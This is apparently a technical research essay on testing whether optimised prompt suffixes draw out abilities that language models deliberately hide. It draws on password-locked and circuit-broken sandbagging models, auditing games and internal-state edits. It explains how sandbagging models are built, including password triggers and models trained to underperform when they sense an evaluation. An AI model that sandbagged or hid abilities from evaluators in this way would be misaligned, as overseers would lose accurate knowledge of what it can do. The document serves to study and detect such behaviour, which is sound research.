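Researchers who study the internal states of language models faced a similar problem. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property from a model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the property may have been present in the model, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the same probe a second task that it can only memorise. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random label, drawn in roughly the real proportions, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. They defined

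selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the flexible probe could have scored high on almost any labelling. Shrinking the flexible probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task.

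To apply this to a suffix, the tester shuffles the correct answers among the training questions and runs the whole search again with the same budget. Each letter is still marked correct as often as before, but on random questions. A single shuffle can match the real answers by chance, so she should repeat it. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which studied geographical knowledge, averaged the results of ten shuffles.

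The shuffled-answer suffix's accuracy on its shuffled training answers shows how well a suffix of that length can fit answers unrelated to the questions. Its accuracy on real held-out questions shows how much of the original gain is possible without training on correctly paired questions and answers. If C is the correct answer to 40% of the questions, it is still the answer to 40% after shuffling, so a suffix that forces C will score 40% either way. The suffix can also still improve accuracy by fixing the answer format, because the search still rewards a readable letter.

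Subtracting the second score from the real suffix's score can overestimate or underestimate how much of the result is due to elicitation. In the earlier example, a model always says yes, with log-odds of +3 when yes is correct and +1 when no is correct. A suffix that subtracts 2 makes every answer right. On a test where yes and no are correct equally often, the model's average loss with shuffled answers is 1.18. The same suffix lowers this to 0.81, so a search on shuffled answers may well find it. The subtraction would then give zero, even though the suffix has uncovered real knowledge.

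The search might instead find a suffix that makes the model give yes and no a probability of 0.5 each on every question. That lowers the loss on shuffled answers further, to 0.69, but it suppresses the model's knowledge, so the comparison would make the real suffix look better than it is. The tester should therefore also check the shuffled-answer suffix's balanced accuracy by itself. If it is repeatedly above chance on held-out questions, the information must have come from the model, because the random answers can't have supplied any about those questions.

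Shuffling answers across all the questions also destroys shortcuts that the tester may want to keep in the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To keep this shortcut in one of its controls, the study shuffled labels only among states at the same position. For facts about manufacturers, the tester could shuffle answers only among products whose names start with the same word. The Chevrolet Impala would still be matched with Chevrolet, so the control suffix could exploit the name as easily as the real suffix could.

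### Searching for a wrong answer

The last comparison suffix measures how easily the search can force an answer. The tester picks a letter, such as B, and searches for a suffix that makes the model choose B on questions where B is wrong. If the share of B answers on held-out questions of this kind rises from, say, 20% to 95%, a suffix of that length can force answers on this test, and a similar search for correct answers may have done the same. If the share hardly moves, forcing is a less likely explanation for a large gain, although a better optimiser might have forced B.

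The researcher should not choose the wrong answers by a rule based on the right ones, such as always taking the next letter. A suffix that made the model follow this rule on held-out questions would be evidence that the model knows the correct answers.

### Models that lack the ability

An ability-absent model is a comparison model known to lack the tested ability, so any gain on it must come from something other than elicitation. The tester should repeat the whole suffix search on that model rather than reuse the original suffix. Suffixes often fail to transfer between models, so if the original suffix produced no gain, the tester couldn't tell whether it had failed to transfer or there was no ability to elicit.

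A model with random weights has learned nothing, so we can be surest that it lacks the ability being tested. But it may also be hard to steer, so AutoPrompt's score of zero on such a network in Zhong and colleagues' experiments didn't rule out forcing.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a similar conflict between the two kinds of control. They optimised a prompt of 200 soft tokens to make GPT-2 label parts of speech, and it reached 94.3% accuracy. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the same method reached 13.1%, hardly better than always giving the most common label (12.6%). This suggests that the prompt could learn very little by itself. But when they gave each word a random label, the prompt for the trained GPT-2 still reached 74.5%, so it could evidently supply a great deal of arbitrary information when it had a working language model to build on. A suffix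 of 20 real tokens holds far less information than 200 soft ones, but a low score with random weights still doesn't show that the suffix adds little to a trained model.

A smaller model from the same family understands language, so the search can steer it more normally, but it differs from the large model in many ways besides the tested ability. On Greenblatt's generated arithmetic, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 58.7%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 went from 8.0% to 9.2%, which could be chance. Counting to 100 was enough to produce the larger gain, but a tester who saw only these scores might conclude that her suffix had brought out a special ability in the large model. A smaller model may also have part of the ability, in which case a gain on it would be partly elicitation.

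A model never trained on the relevant knowledge is better, if the tester can get one. For facts, she could use an older model and ask about later events. She could also train one copy of a model on documents about invented people and places, and another on similar documents with different facts. The second copy could then only guess the first copy's facts. This is much harder for a broad skill such as arithmetic, because a model that has never seen arithmetic will have missed a good deal else. A model may also work out what it was never taught from related material, such as a chemical's properties from those of similar chemicals.

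### When removed knowledge is only hidden

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, usually by training it until it stops giving the right answers. The edited model seems useful for comparison because it is otherwise close to the original, but the training rewards a change in the model's answers, which can happen even if the model keeps the knowledge and stops using it. A low score after removal is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, just as the low scores of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models didn't mean they had lost their abilities.

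The same score can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the edited model still has the knowledge. Suppose the model scores 25% on a four-option test, and a suffix found by a new search raises this to 45% on held-out questions. If the knowledge is gone, the suffix must have raised the score by forcing answers or teaching the model, and the tester should distrust similar gains on the original model. If the knowledge is still there, the suffix has drawn out what the developers failed to remove, and the result is evidence that the suffix can elicit ability.

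The tester can look for hidden knowledge by retraining the edited model on some of the removed facts and testing it on other removed facts that can't be inferred from them. If retraining brings those back too, the model had probably kept them. If it doesn't, another method might still recover them, so this check can't prove that the removal succeeded. The tester should treat the edited model as lacking the ability only after several serious attempts at recovery have failed, and should preferably use it alongside a model that never had the knowledge.

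### A normal model with nothing hidden

When the tester suspects sandbagging, she also needs an honest model of about the same ability. Unlike an ability-absent model, it has the ability and uses it, so it shows how much the suffix helps a model that isn't holding back. If the suffix raises both the suspect's and the honest model's scores from 50% to 60%, she has no reason to think that it stopped any sandbagging.

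The comparison is harder when the two models' scores start far apart. An honest model that already gets 90% right can gain at most 10 points, so a small gain there doesn't show that a 30-point gain on the suspect came from ending its sandbagging. An honest model may also underperform because the prompt suits it poorly. Outside experiments, the tester will rarely have an honest model that is otherwise identical to the suspect. An earlier version of the suspect is a possible substitute, but the tester would have to assume that it wasn't sandbagging.

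### A different task that needs the same ability

A suffix that brings out an ability may also help on other tasks that use that ability. A tester who found a suffix on multiple-choice chemistry questions could apply it unchanged to problems that ask for a number, or to worked solutions in which the model has to find the mistake, because a suffix that only pushes the model towards the letter C can't help with either.

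The second task needs a different set of answers as well as a different subject. One of Jev's suffixes worked on five other datasets, but all the tasks had yes/no answers and the suffix pushed the model towards "no" every time. Neutral filler can also improve several tasks, so the tester should run her neutral filler on the second task too.

A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to try each selected string on the other tasks. The string "learnt", chosen for classifying customer reviews as positive or negative, scored 93.8% on the 64 examples used to choose it, but only 48.4% and 43.8% when the model classified two sets of film reviews the same way. GPT-2 XL could clearly judge film reviews, since it scored 81.2% and 82.8% on those sets with "Answer:".

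The string chosen for the first set of film reviews also scored exactly 43.8% (28 of 64) on the second set. Two unrelated strings would produce the same score if each made the model give the same answer to every review. In that case, the strings were hiding the model's ability on the second task, and a tester who looked only at the transfer scores would have concluded that it had none.

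## What happens on models whose hidden ability is known?

Testers could tell that GPT-2 XL was able to judge film reviews because another prompt had already elicited the ability. They have no such prompt for a model suspected of sandbagging, so they can't check whether a suffix has recovered all of the hidden ability, a small part or none. Researchers address this by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known property, which in this case is a hidden ability. They record both its suppressed score and its full score. A successful elicitation method should raise the model's score from the suppressed level to the full one. If the score ends up well above that, the method has added something beyond the hidden ability.

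### How a password lock works

The usual model organism is a password-locked model, which performs well only when a certain string is in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. They trained a capable model on two kinds of example:

training set = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)},

where x is a problem. The weak answers came from a less capable model that had learned to attempt the task. After training, the locked model solves problems when the password surrounds them and imitates the weaker model when it doesn't. Greenblatt and colleagues built such locks for programming, competition maths, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, where the strong answers were simply the correct letters.

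Researchers then try to bring out the ability without the password, and measure

recovery = (score with the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

The password must not help with the task, or the full score would overstate what the model can do. In their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues barred passwords that gave any relevant information. They also required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task.

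Recovery can mislead on multiple-choice tests because many locked models score below chance. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) built 48 sandbagging models and listed the locked and unlocked scores for each. One Llama 3 model answered 2% of four-option science questions correctly when locked and 89% with the password. If a suffix made this model answer C every time, and C were correct on a quarter of the questions, recovery would be (25 − 2) / (89 − 2) = 26%, even though the suffix had elicited no knowledge.

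On another of their Llama 3 models, which scored 26% when sandbagging and 91% when honest, the same suffix would produce a recovery of about zero. When sandbagging, that model and 15 of the others gave the same letter to every test question, so the suffix would only replace one constant letter with another. A tester should therefore work out how much guessing alone would recover before drawing conclusions from a small recovery.

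### Training on a few examples

Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning. They kept the problems for elicitation and the final test separate from those used to train the lock. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, they needed a few hundred examples. They suggest that a whole written answer gives the model more information than a letter does, and is harder to memorise.

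A single worked solution can't teach a model to program or to solve competition maths, so these recoveries are good evidence of elicitation. Recoveries that use a few hundred labelled letters are more ambiguous evidence, because the letters could also teach the model something about the answer key.

In one check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on more of the weak answers, which were no better than what the models already produced. Surprisingly, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. They calculate that this effect explains only a small part of the recovery from good demonstrations, but it shows that disturbing a lock in almost any way can produce a small gain.

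They also tried rewarding the model for correct answers instead of showing it any. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability when the locked model's visible performance was good enough. It worked less well on maths when the model had learned to imitate a very weak solver, because the model seldom produced a correct solution to reward. A suffix search that uses known correct answers doesn't depend on the model producing them first, but it carries a greater risk of forcing those answers.

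### An auditing game with honest models

Unlike experiments that use only locked models, Taylor and colleagues' study, published in December 2025, included separate honest models. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers based on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless a trigger was present. The other three were honest, though two had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the first team had made them.

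In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They relied mainly on prompts, including worked examples and 16 system prompts, some of which contained Bible verses or instructions to underperform. Prompting improved the score of Cedar, a model that sandbagged on many tasks, less than it improved the scores of two honest models. Even unrelated prompts improved some honest models. The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly suspected all three honest ones. They also said they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

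In the second phase, they could fine-tune each model on a correct demonstration from the task. One demonstration fully restored Cedar's performance, and they identified the model as a sandbagger. They ran out of time to try fine-tuning on the hacking exercises, where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. A later check showed that fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points.

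Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training can't have come from undoing the lock. Oak may have had more ability than even the password brought out, or the demonstration may have taught it something. Without the password score, a tester would have greatly overestimated the sandbagging.

Normal models improved too. One demonstration raised an honest model's score on hard science questions and the small reference model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by ten points each. In noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The demonstration had taught them how to win, so even one example can be too many for a test of hidden ability if it contains the whole answer.

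The investigators also kept the training stage with the highest test score, which favours lucky results. They did the same for honest and sandbagging models, so the comparison is still useful, but the individual gains are probably somewhat too high. After the second phase they had classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A gain on an honest model may be welcome to a tester who only wants to know what the model can do, but it is a false positive for a tester looking for sandbagging.

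### What fixed prompts recover

Greenblatt and colleagues tried a few prompts, as a check, on a model whose maths ability they had locked behind a password. Worked examples, two well-known jailbreaks and most altered versions of the password failed, and only prompts very close to the real password raised the score. But they had made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks, and they advise against using these models to judge prompting methods.

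In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state). They also built a harder model organism, the circuit-broken model, which has a password lock and further training that changes its internal states whenever the password is absent. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden multiple-choice ability but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation in the circuit-broken model.

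*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) retested several methods on Hofstätter and colleagues' Mistral models. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Base" and "instruct" are the versions of Mistral before and after training to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
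|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening phrase | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

The opening phrase is the closest of these methods to a universal suffix. The researchers started every reply with the same short phrase, which commits the model to giving the correct answer. On both password-locked models, this worked about as well as five worked examples, so a short string that is the same for every question can undo at least some locks. On the circuit-broken instruct model, it scored about the same as guessing on four-option questions.

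Fine-tuning scored low on the password-locked models, but the study's main comparisons used only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple choice. The low scores therefore don't show that fine-tuning is a weak method.

When the researchers told unlocked models to underperform on MMLU, the opening phrase raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27.3% to 67.8% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 47.3% to 42.3%. One hand-written phrase is therefore a poor test of whether any suffix would work.

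### Editing the model's internal states

Three studies from August and November 2026 recover hidden ability by changing what happens inside the model while it answers. They are relevant here because some of these changes are the same for every question, as a universal suffix is.

Le and colleagues first record the model's internal state on about 40 questions, once when it is honest and once when it is locked. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v. They then change the state h on new questions to

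h − (h · v)v + t v,

where v has length one and t is the average position of the honest states along it. The first subtraction removes the state's current position along v, and the last term puts the honest position in its place. They make this edit at up to five layers of the model.

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on held-out science questions. The same kind of edit along a random direction recovered almost none of it, and accuracy with the password stayed the same. Full recovery meant accuracy far above the 25% that always answering with the same letter would give. Since the edit carries no information about individual questions, the knowledge must have come from the model.

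The results also explain why steering had seemed to fail. In one small Qwen model, the average position along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues shifted the position from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance and then rose sharply. Shifts too small to reach that point have almost no effect, so a tester who tried only small ones could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

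However, the honest states came from runs with the password, which a tester wouldn't have for a real sandbagger. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, on a different task, recovery fell to about 28%. This beat their random controls, but guessing could recover about as much on a lock that holds accuracy near zero.

Tan and colleagues tested whether editing a single layer is enough. They used 40 questions to find the direction, 20 others to choose the layer and 100 more to test the edit. The edit recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of the 33 models that were not circuit-broken, with a median of 96%. When they used the same direction and layer on a second set of science questions, 25 of the 33 reached the 70% threshold and the median was 82%. The median recovery on the circuit-broken models was 2%. Tan and colleagues report each model's honest accuracy, but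 not how the edit affects a model that already answers honestly.

The November study switches off attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. It selects heads whose activity becomes less connected with that of related heads when the model sandbags. When Mistral-24B was instructed to underperform on MMLU, switching off these heads raised its accuracy from 24.3% to 53.0%. Switching off the same number of random heads instead resulted in 22.4%. Across four models and four ways of grouping the heads, accuracy when the models answered honestly never fell by more than 1.25 points. The researchers used 400 questions for tuning and tested on others.

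For the password-locked models, they used the fixed opening phrase as a stand-in for honesty, so they didn't need the password. But switching off heads added at most 1.4 points to what the prompts had already recovered. A version that also trained a small number of new parameters on correct answers reached about 52% on both models, similar to the prompts alone.

Controls with random directions and random heads show that the choice of edit matters but, like scrambled suffixes, they don't rule out forced answers. None of the three studies reports accuracy separately for each correct letter. This matters little where accuracy returns to 90%, if the correct letters are reasonably balanced, but it matters more where accuracy only partly recovers.

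The checks on honest accuracy also provide little evidence about false positives, because they use the same model in its honest state, where it often scores above 90% and has little room to improve. They mainly show that an edit does little damage.

### Why working code is stronger evidence

A suffix can supply an answer letter, but not a different working program for each of a hundred problems. So if the suffix is fixed before the tester chooses the problems, and the model then writes programs that pass the tests, nearly all the content of those programs must come from the model.

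Le and colleagues therefore also locked models that write short Python programs. The models reproduced correct solutions when given the password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers ran every program against its tests. The last column of the table shows how much the same edit lowered the model's score when the password was present.

| Model | Gap between locked and full score | Recovery | Loss with the password present |
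|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 39 points | 99% | 1 point |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58 points | 92% | 4 points |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24 points | 105% | None |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 points | 39% | 22 points |

An edit along a random direction recovered almost nothing. The first three models are specialised for programming, but Qwen3-4B is a general model. On Qwen3-4B, the edit recovered much less and did serious damage, which may partly explain the low recovery. Nobody has shown that the edit works on Hofstätter and colleagues' harder code models.

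Multiple-choice tests can hide such damage. Le and colleagues applied their edit to Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken model, and the edit recovered 89% of the gap as measured by the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%. The model could evidently pick the right letter even when it couldn't write a usable answer.

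The edit was the same on every question, so correct letters on most questions are still evidence of knowledge, and that result doesn't mean the letters were forced. But correct letters are weak evidence that someone could get useful work out of the model, which is often what a safety tester needs to know.

Coding scores can still mislead in other ways. A suffix can raise a score through format repair, by making the model put its program where the grader can find it, and an incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests. But the tester can read the programs and run more tests on them, which she can't do with a single-letter answer.

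### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a lock added by brief fine-tuning may be much shallower than real sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that a locked model can follow one simple rule about the password, whereas a real model might hide abilities for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The locked model's training also includes the strong behaviour, which may make that behaviour unusually easy to bring back.

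They tested part of this objection with small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some had the lock from the beginning of training, and others received it later through fine-tuning. The models locked from the beginning also unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations. This is some reassurance that the results aren't peculiar to late fine-tuning. However, the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial, so the ratio could be very different in a large model.

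Taylor and colleagues think the bias could go in either direction. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might adapt to elicitation attempts, unlike a password-locked model. It might also perform well when it suspects it is being trained and sandbag otherwise. But it may have to reason about when and how to underperform, and a tester could notice that reasoning. The team's own models learned when to underperform directly from training, so they didn't need to reason about it.

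Le and colleagues built a more natural sandbagger. They rewarded a model for wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and for right answers otherwise, and varied the wording so that no single password controlled the sandbagging. Their edit recovered between 95% and 101% of the gap in three families of models. When they trained a model in a similar way to sandbag in freely written answers, the edit failed on three of four valid attempts unless it also damaged the writing. They leave open whether the method would work on sandbagging that arose by itself.

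They also found that a direction taken from a model instructed to sandbag recovered almost nothing when used to undo a fine-tuned lock, although each kind of sandbagging could be undone with its own direction. This strengthens the objection, because a method developed on one kind of artificial lock may miss sandbagging with a different cause. This is less of a problem for a suffix search, which is run from scratch on each suspect model and optimizes for correct answers instead of relying on a known internal direction. But real sandbagging could still be harder for the search to overcome than any lock it has been tested on.

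### The missing experiment

None of these studies searched for a universal suffix made of real tokens and tested it on a model with a known hidden ability. The closest attempt is a universal soft prompt that Le and colleagues trained on their own circuit-broken model, which recovered at most 2% of the gap. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% on that model, so the soft prompt's failure is weak evidence about how well a suffix could work on a model with an ordinary lock.

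Such an experiment would be fairly simple. The researchers would train two copies of a model on different facts about the same invented people, as suggested earlier, and give both the same kind of password lock. The second copy would then be an ability-absent model for the first copy's facts.

1. Without using the password, search for a suffix on each copy with the same budget. Use questions about the first copy's facts, with each letter correct equally often.
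2. Score both suffixes on held-out questions about other facts that can't be inferred from the training questions. Rotate the options and report accuracy for each correct letter.
3. Compare the first copy's score with its locked score and its password score, and with the scores from random suffixes and a plain instruction.
4. Ask for the same facts as written answers, with the suffix unchanged.
5. Repeat the search on an honest copy that knows the facts and has no lock.

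If the suffix brings the first copy close to its password score and leaves the second at chance, the search has elicited the hidden knowledge. If both copies improve by the same amount, the gain comes from something else, such as forcing or a clue in the wording of the options. If neither improves, the search has missed an ability that the first copy certainly has. Repeating the experiment on many locks would show how often that happens.

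The password also allows a check on individual questions. Suppose the first copy gets 80 of 100 questions right with the password, and 40 right with a suffix instead. If the suffix forces the answer C, and C is correct on 40% of both the 80 questions and the other 20, the copy will get 32 of the 80 right and 8 of the 20. If the suffix elicits knowledge, few of the correct answers should be among the 20. On those 20 questions, the copy should also tend to repeat the wrong answers it gives with the password.

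Tan and colleagues stored the internal traces that a password leaves in the model and inserted them while it answered new questions, which has almost the same effect as typing the password. The real password, |DEPLOYMENT-7731|, restored full performance, but so did |DEPLOYMENT-0000| and |GALVANIZE-9137|, even on circuit-broken models. A search could therefore succeed by finding any string that looks enough like a password. That would elicit the ability, but researchers would learn little from it about a model that sandbags without a password.

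Some existing models avoid this problem because their triggers aren't strings that a suffix could copy. Oak's trigger was the indentation of a list of tools earlier in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues made one lock that depended on whether a maths problem was in English or Spanish. A suffix comes after the question and can't change either of these, so if it unlocked such a model on held-out problems, it would have to do so without reproducing the trigger.

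## How much of a gain can be credited to elicitation?

Researchers who ran that experiment would have to estimate from its scores how much ability the suffix had elicited. The scores in this table are invented. They assume 1,000 held-out questions with four options each, and a separate suffix search of the same size on each model.

| | No suffix | Suffix found for that model | Password |
|---|---|---|---|
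| Locked model | 24% | 61% | 68% |
| Ability-absent model | 25% | 33% | Not applicable |

The locked model gains 37 points and the ability-absent model gains 8. The tester takes those 8 points as a measure of what the search can achieve by forcing, teaching and other means, and credits the rest to elicitation:

credited gain = (61 − 24) − (33 − 25) = 29 points.

The password raises the locked model's score by 44 points, and the suffix elicits 29 points, or about 66% of the hidden performance. Without the comparison model, the evaluator would have credited the suffix with 37 points, or 84%. If she were testing a real model suspected of hiding an ability, she would have no password score, so she could report the 29 points but not the percentage.

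A score p on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If we treat the four scores as independent, their variances add, so the credited gain has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval of 29 ± 5.6 points. The share of hidden performance is less certain, between about 54% and 78%, because the password score is also an estimate.

### When the subtraction fails

The subtraction assumes that forcing and teaching add the same number of points to both models. This fails if the locked model starts below chance. Suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, the locked model avoids them and scores 5%, and each search finds a suffix that makes its model always answer C. The locked model rises to 25%, while the ability-absent model stays at 25%. Subtracting the two gains credits 20 points to elicitation, although neither model uses the questions to choose its answers.

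The tester can catch this error by comparing the two scores obtained with a suffix. Here both are 25%, so she has no evidence of elicitation. In the main example they are 61% and 33%, and the 28-point difference is close to the credited gain.

The subtraction can also understate the gain from elicitation, because forcing can't add a point on a question the model already answers correctly. To see by how much, the tester has to separate knowledge from guessing.

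### Correcting for guessing

If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, the share it knows is

k = (score − g) / (1 − g).

With g = 25%, the share of questions the locked model answers without guessing is 48% with its suffix and 57% with the password. The same correction turns the credited gain of 29 points into about 39 more such answers per 100 questions. The share of hidden performance stays at 66%, since the correction divides both the credited gain and the password's gain by 0.75.

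However, the ability-absent model shows that a model can score 33% with a suffix without having the ability. Suppose the locked model does equally well on the questions it doesn't know. Then g = 33%, and it knows 42% of the answers with its suffix, about 73% of what it knows with the password. The tester could reasonably report both 66% and 73%, stating the assumption behind each.

The formula counts every answer as either known or guessed. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, will score 50%, which the formula converts to a known share of one third. A model that scores 5% will get −27%, which makes no sense as a share.

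### Comparing answers question by question

The interval of ±5.6 points ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models by their differences on each question. For the credited gain, the tester marks each answer 1 or 0 and computes, for question i,

dᵢ = (change in the locked model's mark) − (change in the ability-absent model's mark).

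These differences still average 29 points. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √1,000, which accounts for some questions being easy or hard for both models.

Pairing results by question is especially useful for comparing two suffixes on one model. Suppose the model scores 61% on 1,000 questions with the searched suffix and 58% with a plain instruction. If we treat the scores as independent, the difference is 3 ± 4.3 points and could easily be luck. But suppose the model gets the same mark with both suffixes on 900 questions, and answers 65 of the others correctly only with the searched suffix and 35 only with the instruction. Pairing the results then gives a difference of 3 ± 2.0 points, so the searched suffix is probably slightly better.

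When a model writes its answers with some randomness, the tester can also average several attempts at each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a 164-question example where averaging cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2. If the tester takes the most probable letter instead, repeating the question doesn't help, because the answer is the same every time.

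Rotating the options creates four versions of each question, but these versions aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem with paraphrases by resampling whole questions. Here, the tester would draw 1,000 questions at random, allowing repeats, keep all four versions of each, and recompute the credited gain. The tester would repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

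The same paper cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for an error that large would widen the interval of ±5.6 points to between ±9 and ±14. The credited gain in the example would still be well above zero, but a gain of 10 points might not be.

The tester also has to allow for the number of comparisons she makes. If she compares her suffix with seven others, the simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by seven, which makes each confidence interval about 37% wider. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

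### Repeating the search

These intervals cover luck in the choice of questions. The search also involves luck, because it starts from a particular string and picks its candidates at random. The tester should therefore repeat it with new random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices. Suppose she runs five searches on each model and gets these invented scores:

| Model | Five searches | Average |
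|---|---|---|
| Locked | 61%, 40%, 58%, 35%, 56% | 50% |
| Ability-absent | 33%, 29%, 31%, 27%, 30% | 30% |

The scores of 61% and 33% in the main example are each the best of five searches. On average, the locked model gains 26 points and the ability-absent model gains 5, so the credited gain is 21 points. The 95% interval is about ±14 points because results vary widely between searches on the locked model. Running more searches would narrow the interval, but adding more questions would hardly change it.

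A tester who wants to know what the model can do should report the result from the best suffix. She should choose that suffix on a development set and give the ability-absent model the same number of attempts. To measure how well the search method works, she should report the average across suffixes instead.

### Measuring how much the model had to learn

Subtracting the ability-absent model's gain removes the effect of teaching only if both models learn equally well from the training questions. The locked model might learn more from the same hint, so a direct measure of learning would help. Donoway and colleagues propose one for fine-tuning, called excess description length.

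They record the model's loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, and add up these losses. Then they subtract the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ L(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*).

Here θᵢ₋₁ are the weights after i − 1 examples, θ* are the final weights, and L_test is the average loss on new examples. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The sum is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has an identical copy of the model and trains it the same way. The subtracted term is the number of bits the answers would still take with the final weights. The difference estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed.

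For example, suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, at a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end with a loss of 0.5 bits after 100 examples. One model's loss drops after 5 examples, so its excess description length is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. The other's drops after 80 examples, so its excess description length is 80 × 1.5 = 120 bits. They end up equally good, but we would suspect that the first model already had most of the ability.

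Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to explain what the measure captures:

- **Random answers.** If the training answers are random, nothing the model learns from them helps on new questions, so the expected value is zero.
- **Choosing between rules.** A single example can be very informative. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. If the answer is yes, the learner has identified the rule, and this one surprising answer supplied 3 bits.
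- **Rare cases.** A rule that saves 1 bit per question but applies to only 10% of questions saves 0.1 bits per question on average.
- **Many separate concepts.** If a task has K concepts and the model must see each one, early examples help little with new questions. The value per example rises until the model has seen about 1.8K examples, then falls as examples start repeating known concepts.
- **Format.** A model often learns the answer format in the first few examples, which can produce an early burst of information. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

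They use these to derive a different pattern for each kind of learning. In elicitation, the total is small relative to the improvement, and the value per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. In teaching, the total is large, and the value per example may rise at first. They report that experiments on Llama, Qwen and other models fit these patterns. When they first taught a model multiplication in a different notation, the information it needed for the original task fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure responds to what a model has already learned.

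*Bits That Count* reports similar results on arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single example was enough.

### Does the measure work for a suffix?

Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, which changes the weights. A tester could adapt their measure by optimizing the suffix instead. She would search for a suffix using the first ten questions, record its loss on the next ten, add those to the search set, and repeat. This adaptation has not been validated and raises several problems.

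Excess description length depends on how quickly the search learns as well as on what it learns. Suppose the suffix does nothing useful until the search has seen 400 questions, and then cuts the loss from 2 bits per question to 0.5. The excess description length is 400 × 1.5 = 600 bits, but a 20-token suffix can hold only about 299 bits, so most of the 600 must reflect a slow search. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the training method, and the effect is easy to see here because a suffix can hold so little.

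The proof that the expected value can't be negative also assumes that no training step makes the model worse on average. Greedy coordinate gradient can break this assumption because some of its steps raise the loss.

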